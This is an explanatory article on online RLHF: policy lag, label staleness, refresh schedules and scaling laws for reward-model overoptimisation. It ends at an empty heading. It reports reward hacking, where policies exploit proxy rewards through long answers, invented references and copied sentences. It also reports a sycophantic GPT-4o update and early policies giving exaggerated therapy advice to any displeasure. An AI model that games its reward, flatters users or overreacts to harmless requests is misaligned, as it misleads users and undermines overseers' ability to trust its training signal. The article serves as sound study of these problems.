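# Staleness, latency and asynchronous pipelines in online RLHF

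## What is online RLHF, and what in it can be out of date?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has a formula for, such as whether a summary is useful or a reply is rude. People pick the better of two answers, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method much of its modern form, using Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Researchers later applied the method to language models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release.

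In online RLHF, people keep judging the model's answers while it trains. Training changes those answers, so a predictor of human preferences fitted to last month's answers may be inaccurate on this month's. Developers therefore keep collecting judgements on the newest answers. But the model changes faster than people can judge its answers, so every such pipeline learns partly from old data.

### The loop

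The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Each iteration of the loop starts when the policy writes two responses to the same prompt. A judge marks the better one, and that mark is a preference label. Once there are enough labels, developers use them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$.

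Judges never hand out numbers, though. To get from comparisons to scores, most RLHF work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The right side raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the judge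 answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is far better.

Next the policy writes responses to a large set of prompts. No person reads these. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so as to raise this quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

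Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and responses $y$ that the policy writes. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The logarithm compares how likely the two policies are to write the same response. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference, or KL distance, which measures in nats how far training has moved the policy. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as it was under the reference gets a penalty of $2.3\beta$.

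In practice, the KL penalty coefficient can be very small. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it to 0.001. The KL distance typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and they wondered whether they needed it at all. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the coefficient to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs. With so small a penalty, the results depend heavily on whether the reward model still matches what people like.

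After some number of updates, the developers ask the judges to label pairs from the current policy, then refit the reward model. Each such cycle is a label refresh. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this same loop and adds the new labels to the old ones instead of replacing them.

Three algorithms for the update step will keep coming up:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares the probability of what the policy wrote under its current weights with the probability under the slightly older weights that produced it, and clips that ratio so that no single batch can push the policy too far. It also trains a value model, a further network that estimates what score to expect.
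- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value model. It samples several responses to one prompt and grades each against the rest of the group.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and works on the labelled pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy.

The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In online DPO, the policy generates new pairs throughout training and a reward model ranks the responses in each pair. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested online DPO among other methods.

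### Three clocks

The parts of this loop run at very different speeds. A policy update takes seconds to minutes, depending on model size and response length. Many pipelines generate responses on one set of machines and train on another, so the learner must send its new weights to the generation machines, which it does every few updates. The number of updates between transfers is the synchronisation interval.

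Collecting new human labels also takes time. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds to compare two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Comparing long chat responses takes longer, and organising the workforce adds further delay. Bai and colleagues refreshed their models roughly once a week. According to Lambert, commercial vendors also deliver in weekly batches, over a contract that might run for six weeks. A label refresh therefore takes hours at best and often weeks.

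Training could pause until the labels come back, but the machines cost so much that hardly anyone wants to do this. The agent does not have to wait for the human, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes as key to the method's practicality. The 2017 design already ran policy training, labelling and reward fitting as three parallel processes.

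Two different things can then be out of date. The gap between the second clock and the first produces policy lag: the number of learner updates between the policy that wrote a response and the policy that learns from it. The slow human clock produces label staleness, which is how far the current policy has moved from the policy whose responses the judges labelled for the current reward model. Take a run that never pauses and makes one update a minute:

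| Update | Time since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 h | The policy writes pairs of responses, and the pairs go out to the judges |
| 1,200 | 20 h | The labels are back; developers refit the reward model and put it to use |
| 1,998 | 33 h 18 min | A generating machine, holding the weights of update 1,998, writes a response |
| 2,000 | 33 h 20 min | The learner trains on that response, using the reward model's score |

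At update 2,000, the response is two updates old, but the reward model that scores it was trained on labels 2,000 updates old. Reducing the policy lag from two updates to one would not make those labels any newer. The reward model was already 1,200 updates, or 20 hours, behind when it went into service. This delay is the label latency, the time from sampling responses for labelling to using a reward model refitted on those labels. On a weekly schedule at the same pace, about 10,000 updates would pass between refreshes.

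Counting updates is only a rough way to measure label staleness, because what matters is how much the policy's responses have changed. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL distance from the starting policy grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. On that pattern, the second thousand updates add three times as much distance as the first thousand. Sometimes the count has no clear meaning, as when Bai and colleagues trained a new policy for each weekly round, on a mix of old and new labels, instead of continuing to train the previous one. KL distance can still be used in that case if it is measured from the policy whose responses were labelled. The penalty in the training objective uses the distance from the reference policy. The two distances are equal only as long as the labelled responses came from the reference policy, and after the first refresh they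 usually did not.

A learner can correct for policy lag, at least in part, by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This is the ratio that PPO clips. There is no equivalent correction for a stale reward model. If the policy starts closing every answer with a confident but invented reference, and no response in the labelled pairs did this, there are no judgements of the habit to reweight, and the reward model's score for it is extrapolated from other responses.

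Policy lag is the easier of the two to study because researchers can set it directly, without human judges. Noukhovitch and colleagues used a lag of one update in their asynchronous runs. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested lags of up to 128 steps on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use benchmarks. These lags measure the age of the responses, so they can't be used to judge how old a set of preference labels can safely become.

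### Two meanings of "online"

Christiano and colleagues reported that collecting feedback online kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward function. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) contains what looks like the opposite finding, namely that the fully online version of its method is vulnerable to reward hacking. (Reward hacking, overoptimisation and reward exploitation are names for the same thing: the policy's reward-model score rises while true preference stalls or falls.)

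Both can be right because they use "online" differently. In the 2017 experiments, people kept labelling new behaviour, and their answers updated the reward model. In the 2025 method, "online" means that the current policy generates responses and a given reward function scores them immediately, without any new human labels.

This second usage is very common in work on language models. Noukhovitch and colleagues call the dominant form of RLHF online, meaning that the model generates responses, a reward model scores them and the model learns from the result. They fit their reward model once, before training starts. Label staleness builds up in such a run because the policy changes while the labels stay the same. But the experiment varies only the policy lag, so it does not measure the value of fresher labels.

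Other authors reserve "online" for training that collects fresh labels. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes online from offline algorithms by whether they can make further queries to the source of preferences during training. The online version with large batches and infrequent updates is called iterative RLHF. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes a drawback of the online setting, which is that it requires custom data collection during training. Bai and colleagues put "online" in quotation marks and warned that their use was unconventional because they trained a new model in each round.

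The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) says that the field has no agreed definition of online RLHF. It treats the reward model's output as a signal from the environment, which makes ordinary RLHF online, but notes that some researchers class RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline. The second definition is more useful for studying staleness, because a frozen reward model can be months out of date even if it returns scores instantly.

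"On-policy" is also used in more than one sense. Strictly, it means that the latest version of the policy generated the data for an update. Lambert notes that people use the term more loosely for preference data, to mean responses from the current family of models. A dataset described as on-policy in that looser sense may come from a checkpoint weeks older than the one being trained.

### A reward model in place of the judges

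The most direct way to measure how much stale labels harm training is to train many policies under different labelling schedules and ask people, at many points in each run, whether the answers are actually improving. This requires an enormous number of human comparisons, particularly where the differences are small. Most controlled studies therefore use a substitute for human judgement, usually following the set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced.

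The study treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each proxy plays the part of the ordinary reward model in real training. The policy trains against the proxy, while the gold model scores the policy's responses without influencing them. When the proxy score keeps climbing but the gold score starts to fall, the policy is exploiting the proxy.

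The gold model is normally much larger than the proxy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture fully. They also thought the original labels were too clean, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. They therefore ran their experiments both with perfect labels and with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong.

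This makes the simulation less tidy, but the scoring function is still fixed and its errors are random. People get tired, disagree for reasons, and may change their standards as the answers they see improve. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that real labellers can be fooled into choosing an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Their simulation cannot reproduce this mistake because it defines the gold score as the truth. They add that the results may not transfer to real settings because reward models resemble one another, so a gold model may share blind spots with its proxy.

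There is some direct evidence that human judges and a scoring function are not interchangeable. Christiano and colleagues ran their tasks with human judges and also with a synthetic judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On some tasks, the agent trained on human feedback beat an agent trained on the true reward, possibly because the human judgements gave it more useful guidance during the task. The tasks involved games and robots, and the size of the effect for language models is unknown.

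These studies have two further weaknesses as a way to study staleness. Their gold models were themselves fitted to human labels on an earlier model's responses, so when the simulated policy moves far enough from those responses, the scores treated as true are out of date as well. A gold model also returns labels immediately, so anyone who wants to simulate a week's wait for labels has to add the delay explicitly.

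## Why does a reward model fitted to old labels become exploitable?

A reward model is most accurate on responses similar to the ones people labelled. Training moves the policy towards other responses, where the scores are less reliable. Some are too high and others too low. The policy learns to write more of whatever scores well, so it ends up favouring responses whose scores are too high.

### How training selects errors

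Suppose judges compare summaries of 50 to 150 words and usually prefer the longer one because it leaves less out. A reward model can predict these labels well by giving longer summaries higher scores. If training pushes the policy to 400 words, the reward model still gives high scores, though readers may be annoyed by the length. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as their example. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

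The usual accuracy test can miss such a rule. Developers hold back some labelled pairs and check how often the reward model predicts the judges' choice, but those pairs come from the same old policy as the training pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training responses and on the optimised policy's responses. The held-out pairs cannot reveal that gap because they contain no responses from the optimised policy.

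Collecting more labels on old responses does not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the first policy's responses is an inconsistent estimate for a later policy, meaning that some error remains however much data is used. A reward model too simple to match people's preferences everywhere will be wrong on some responses, and fitting pushes the errors towards responses that nobody labelled.

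Best-of-n sampling can exploit a reward model even if the policy's weights never change. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model picked answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses it picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a much smoother pattern.

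### Two reward models from one dataset

Bai and colleagues looked for this problem in models trained on human labels. To avoid collecting more human judgements, they split their existing comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained the policy against one, the train model, and used the other, the test model, only to score the results.

The train and test reward models' average scores for the policy agreed until about 150,000 samples into training, after which the train model's score was higher. The scores agreed early on and later diverged for all seven policy sizes tested, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

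The gap shows that the policy was exploiting errors specific to one half of the data. But both halves contained responses from the same older models, so an error shared by both reward models would raise both scores and leave no gap. Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive for this reason. Exploitation may therefore have begun well before 150,000 samples.

Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes overfitting, where a model does worse on new data for the same task, from over-optimisation, where the model really does improve on the proxy but the proxy differs from the goal. The split-data experiment is closer to a test of overfitting, because the second reward model is also a proxy.

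Bai and colleagues also had people compare snapshots from their final online runs. The policy improved, but by less than the reward model predicted. A significant part of this gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations during training, whereas the human judges held whole conversations with the models, so exploitation can explain only part of the gap.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" attributes its reward model's weakness at high scores to a lack of labelled responses that good. The paper tests this by comparing two policies, each trained using about 44,000 preference comparisons. One dataset came mostly from early models. The other was an even mix of that data, comparisons of best-of-n responses, and comparisons of responses from policies already trained with RLHF. People clearly preferred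 the policy trained on the mix. The datasets were the same size, so at least some of the benefit came from which responses were labelled.

### A formula for the rise and fall

The simulation by Gao and colleagues made it possible to measure the whole curve, including the decline. They plotted the gold score against the square root of the policy's KL distance from its starting point:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

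Bai and colleagues explain that, for a small change in the policy, the KL distance grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to it. The reward should therefore rise roughly linearly with $d$, the square root of the KL distance, and in their runs it did so for much of training.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

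$R(d)$ is the average gold score, scaled so that the starting policy scores zero and one unit is one standard deviation of gold scores. The logarithm is natural. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes the rise slow sooner.

They found the formula by trial and error. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against proxies of different sizes, each fitted to 90,000 comparisons, and looked for a simple curve that matched the gold scores. One value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. The logarithm gives the curve infinite slope at $d = 0$, which cannot be right. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixed the slope but gave substantially worse predictions at larger distances. A power law needed an additional parameter, and its best fits were close to the logarithm.

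Best-of-n sampling followed a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which has stronger support than the curve for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose it after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran an experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the prediction held. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already used those runs to choose the formula.

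The peak follows from setting the slope of the reinforcement learning curve to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At that distance the bracket in the formula equals $\beta$, so the peak gold score is $\beta d^*$. The gold score returns to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, at $d = e \cdot d^*$, or about 2.7 times the peak distance. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than it was before training.

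Dividing the curve by its height at the peak leaves a shape that is the same for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Writing $u$ for $d/d^*$,

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = u\,(1 - \log u)$$

Stopping at half the best distance gives 85% of the possible gain, while going to twice that distance gives 61%. A developer who is unsure of the best distance should therefore stop early.

The peak is hard to locate in advance because its position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from $d \approx 7.4$ to $d \approx 20$. A modest error in estimating $\beta$ can therefore greatly change how long the labels seem usable.

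### What a label refresh adds

Gao and colleagues extended the formula to training with repeated label refreshes. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a reward model fitted to labels on the policy's responses at the start of that round. The first reward model counts as round one. Every round covers $d/k$ and earns the gain that the original formula gives for that distance:

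$$R_k(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The refreshes add $\beta d \log k$ compared with a single round. This gain is larger when the policy moves further and when the reward model deteriorates faster.

If each round covers a distance $s = d/k$, the total gain is $k \cdot s(\alpha - \beta \log s)$. Since $k$ only multiplies the result, the best $s$ is the same $d^*$ for any number of rounds. Each round at that distance adds $\beta d^*$, for a total of $k\beta d^*$.

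Take invented coefficients of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, so the peak is at $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.4$, which is a KL distance of about 55 nats, and its height is about 1.5. The table gives the gold score after one, two and four rounds:

| Total distance $d$ | KL distance from start (nats) | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.7 | 14 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
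| 7.4 | 55 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 14.8 | 218 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 29.6 | 874 | −2.3 | 1.8 | 5.9 |

At $d \approx 14.8$, a policy trained against one reward model has lost more than a third of its peak gain. With one refresh halfway, each reward model is used for its best distance, 7.4, and the score is 3.0. Four rounds over the same total distance raise the score to 5.0, though each reward model is used for only half its best distance. Using each of the four for the full 7.4 would raise the score to 5.9 and take the policy to $d \approx 29.6$.

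These figures depend on several assumptions, including Gao and colleagues' assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant from round to round. That is doubtful, because good responses are harder to tell apart. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the final reward model predicted people's choices with 74% accuracy on pairs from early models, 70% on pairs chosen by best-of-n, and 67% on pairs from online policies. Constant coefficients would also let the gold score rise for as long as developers kept refreshing.

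The formula also assumes that $d$ is additive, so two rounds of 7.4 take the policy 14.8 from its start. This is plausible if every round pushes the policy in much the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, the total would be smaller, just as walking three miles north and four miles east leaves you five miles from home. The assumption affects how gain relates to total distance, but not the best distance for each round.

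The researchers expect the formula to break down when the rounds are very short. Its slope at the origin is infinite, so for a fixed total distance, $\beta d \log k$ grows without limit as $k$ increases. The supply of labels also limits the number of rounds. In the simulation, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so if each round used only its own labels, 90,000 comparisons would be enough for at most about 45 rounds. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

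### Measuring age in distance

None of these formulas includes time, so label age is better measured by $d$, the distance the policy has moved, than in days. If developers pause training for a month, the old labels still fit the policy as well as before, unless the judges' standards have changed. If they speed up training, the same labels may become outdated within hours. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, so the update count is a reasonable substitute while the training settings stay the same.

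The iterated formula assumes that each round starts from the policy that wrote the labelled responses, so it leaves out label latency. If the policy moves by $d = 3$ while the judges are labelling, roughly 3 of the 7.4 useful units in the example are used up before the new reward model scores anything.

A KL penalty can slow the rate at which labels become stale, but it did not make the reward model more reliable in Gao and colleagues' simulation. At any given KL distance, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

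KL distance is an imperfect measure because some changes to a policy increase it without affecting quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter the policy's behaviour a great deal. Reinforcement learning also reached the same stage at a much larger KL distance than best-of-n sampling, so a limit measured with one method should not be applied to another.

### Errors that fresh labels leave in place

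The added gain, $\beta d \log k$, does not depend on $\alpha$. Under the formula's assumptions, refreshes therefore reduce the damage from moving away from the labelled responses but do not correct errors present from the start.

Gao and colleagues connect $\alpha$ with ordinary noise. Imagine that the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, independent of quality, and that both follow a normal distribution. Choosing high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck. The share of the improvement that is real is

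$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold score, three quarters of any gain in proxy score is real. That share stays the same however hard the policy optimises, so this kind of noise slows progress but never causes a decline. The researchers attribute the decline, and most of the $\beta$ term, to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar responses. Refitting the reward model on the same number of new, equally noisy labels would make it familiar with the policy's responses again, without reducing the noise.

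Fresh labels also can't fix a gap caused by the labeling instructions, because new labels collected under the same instructions will have the same gap. When Bai and colleagues collected data on harmful requests, they asked people to pick the more harmful of two responses. The reward model's training data therefore had many examples of what to avoid and few of a thoughtful refusal. Some early policies answered anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated advice, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure.

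Sometimes raters prefer the wrong behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that approved of almost anything users said, and withdrew it within days. According to Lambert, its training included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people in comparison tests preferred the new version. Newer ratings of the same kind would probably have rewarded the flattery again.

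### How the formula has held up

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that proxy and gold scores still diverge when the reward model is a language model that writes out its verdict. In its experiments, which used online DPO to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters, larger reward models generally produced policies with better gold scores.

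The location of the peak is less predictable. In Gao and colleagues' runs, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) did not find this pattern with a method that drops the reference policy and rewards varied output instead. A 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at KL distances where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models showed no immediate collapse. The methods differ, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it is a good reason to remeasure $d^*$ for each new set-up.

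For very small steps, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) derive a better formula in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. The gain is $A\sqrt{\text{KL}} + B \cdot \text{KL}$, or $Ad + Bd^2$ in the notation used here, which has a finite slope of $A$ at the origin. They estimated $A$ and $B$ from human ratings of existing texts, such as summaries and translations, and predicted how average quality would change on other texts as they gave more weight to those with high proxy scores. The predictions were more accurate with both terms than with $A$ alone.

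This changes what very frequent refreshes can achieve. Putting the new formula through the same calculation, with constant coefficients and additive distance, gives

$$k\left[A\,\frac{d}{k} + B\left(\frac{d}{k}\right)^2\right] = Ad + \frac{Bd^2}{k}$$

When $B$ is negative, more refreshes shrink the loss, but the total gain can never exceed $Ad$, and the tenth refresh adds much less than the first. Choi and colleagues tested their formula only up to 0.10 nats and do not predict where quality peaks or falls. In a small experiment with actual DPO training, the gain was about half of what the idealised calculation gave at the same distance.

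Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of labels, which the original formula leaves inside its coefficients. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; \text{KL}\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Moving the policy further helps only until the KL distance reaches about $\log M$. After that, the labels do not contain enough information to support more improvement. The researchers tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gold scores very well, although for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well.

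Under this law, labels from the old policy bring steeply diminishing returns. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about a tenth. But Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and reweighting rather than training a policy, and all their labels came from one fixed reference policy. Their theory also requires that the choice of pairs not depend on earlier labels. A label refresh breaks that condition because the policy that generates the new pairs has already learned from the old labels. They leave this case to future work.

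The refresh term therefore has less support than the single-round curve. Gao and colleagues derived it without testing it in an experiment. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated repeated rounds and found that the improvements began to level off after three. This is hard to reconcile with constant coefficients if the policy moves the best distance in each round.

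## How often do developers collect new labels, and what sets the pace?

In 2017, people compared clips of a policy's behaviour while the policy trained on their earlier answers. By 2020, researchers working on language models had switched to collecting labels in large batches, and developers of chat models later collected them in rounds of about a week. Researchers moved away from live labelling because it made training systems hard to debug and they could not check the labels fast enough, not because the algorithms required it.

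### Labelling during training

Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training, at a declining rate. For Atari games, they began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy and fitted the reward model to these before training the policy. The labelling rate then fell roughly in proportion to $5/(T+5)$, where $T$ is the number of frames played so far, in millions. It had halved after 5 million frames and dropped to a tenth after 45 million. The researchers wanted a usable reward model from the start, then enough new labels to keep up as the policy reached unfamiliar parts of the game. A full run used 5,500 labels, but the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 so that new labels carried enough weight.

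To test whether timing mattered, they also tried collecting labels only at the start of training. The results were poor. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. Both versions used almost the same number of labels, so this is good evidence that timing matters. But the labels came from a synthetic judge, and the policy started from random play, so it had much more to learn than a language model that can already write.

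Live labelling suited these tasks because people could easily keep up with training. They needed five hours to provide about 5,000 labels, while the training run took about a day. Even so, the contractors worked less regularly than the schedule assumed. They signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and sometimes the server had no clips ready. When one contractor departed from the usual schedule, a simulated hopping robot made erratic progress. The researchers suspected that uneven labelling had concentrated the labels on narrow parts of some games.

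Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried live labelling on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their labellers picked the best of four responses, which made better use of the time spent reading the prompt. The researchers set a minimum number of labels for every point in training:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)^2\right]$$

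Here $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training and $N$ is the final total. The policy generates $M$ = 2 million responses during training, of which $n$ have been generated so far. Training paused if the number of labels fell below $l(n)$. The system always had at least 1,000 requests waiting, to keep the labellers busy.

The formula schedules half of the labels collected during training for the first 29% of the policy's responses. The researchers refitted the reward model 19 times after the first fit, at equal steps in the label count, so the refits grew further apart as labeling slowed. If each step was 5% of the labels, the first reward model scored about 50,000 responses and the last nearly 450,000.

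In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, fresh labels seemed to help with summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the policy trained on live labels to one trained on 60,000 labels collected beforehand in 64% of cases according to the paper's results table, or 71% according to its introduction. The researchers still decided to give up live labelling.

Their system ran labelling, reward fitting and policy training together, so a bug in any part could break the whole run. They also found it hard to isolate the effect of changing one part. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, had to adapt its quality checks to a system that used labels soon after they arrived. By the time a check identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. Drops in quality often became apparent only after a training run had finished.

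Even fresh labels can reward the wrong behaviour. The policy trained on 60,000 live labels copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. They may have come to favour copying because it made summaries quicker to check. The researchers say that live collection made quality control harder, and that they failed to detect and penalise the copying.

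### The move to batches

As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed labelling a batch of the policy's responses, fitting the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and repeating. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They sent labellers large batches and retrained the reward model on every label collected so far. They also answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and dismissed the weakest performers. On a test subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

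The researchers had no fixed plan for the batches and chose which policies to sample from according to what seemed best at the time. Their first three reward models used about 10,800, 41,900 and 47,100 labels, and the dataset they released has nearly 65,000. Only about 2,600 of the third reward model's 47,100 labels, or 5.5%, involved a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. A recently refitted reward model may therefore have been trained on very few labels for the kind of response it is about to score.

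Bai and colleagues kept up their weekly refreshes for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons, aiming to get more labels on high-scoring responses. They did much less checking than Stiennon and colleagues, which probably made a weekly cycle easier to keep up. They spot-checked workers' writing instead of testing their judgements, on the theory that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. Workers and researchers were later found to agree about 63% of the time, which is not directly comparable with the 77% for summaries because the tasks differ. The group of workers also changed during the project, and the researchers think its quality probably improved, which makes it harder to judge how much the refreshes helped.

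*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, describes a much larger effort, with weekly batches that added up to 1.4 million comparisons. Meta sampled from its latest models to keep the reward model accurate on their responses. It collected labels more often than it produced new policies. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection, while the report describes five successive policies.

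Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of training, each with new preference labels, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but ran DPO only on the newest batches. A likely reason is that DPO directly changes the probabilities of the responses in each pair, which is less useful if the policy no longer produces similar responses. Meta also made the prompts harder as the model improved. New labels therefore differed from old ones in both prompts and responses, so a gain from one round to the next can't be attributed to freshness alone.

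The table compares the schedules for which the label counts are known. The batch sizes are worked out from the totals.

| Source | Total labels | Labels per refresh | Refresh schedule |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 | Continuous | Throughout training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, largest runs | 60,000 | About 3,000 | 19 refits during one run |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 65,000 | 5,000 to 31,000 | Irregular |
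| Bai and colleagues, online phase | 22,000 | About 4,400 | Roughly weekly |
| *Llama 2* | 1.4 million | About 100,000 | Weekly batches |

These schedules describe past practice, and the leading developers may now follow quite different ones. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training data, found a count of comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 3 it quotes only general statements about larger and better datasets, and for Llama 4 only a vague remark about using language models to select good prompts and responses. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is also unknown.

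### Retraining on user signals

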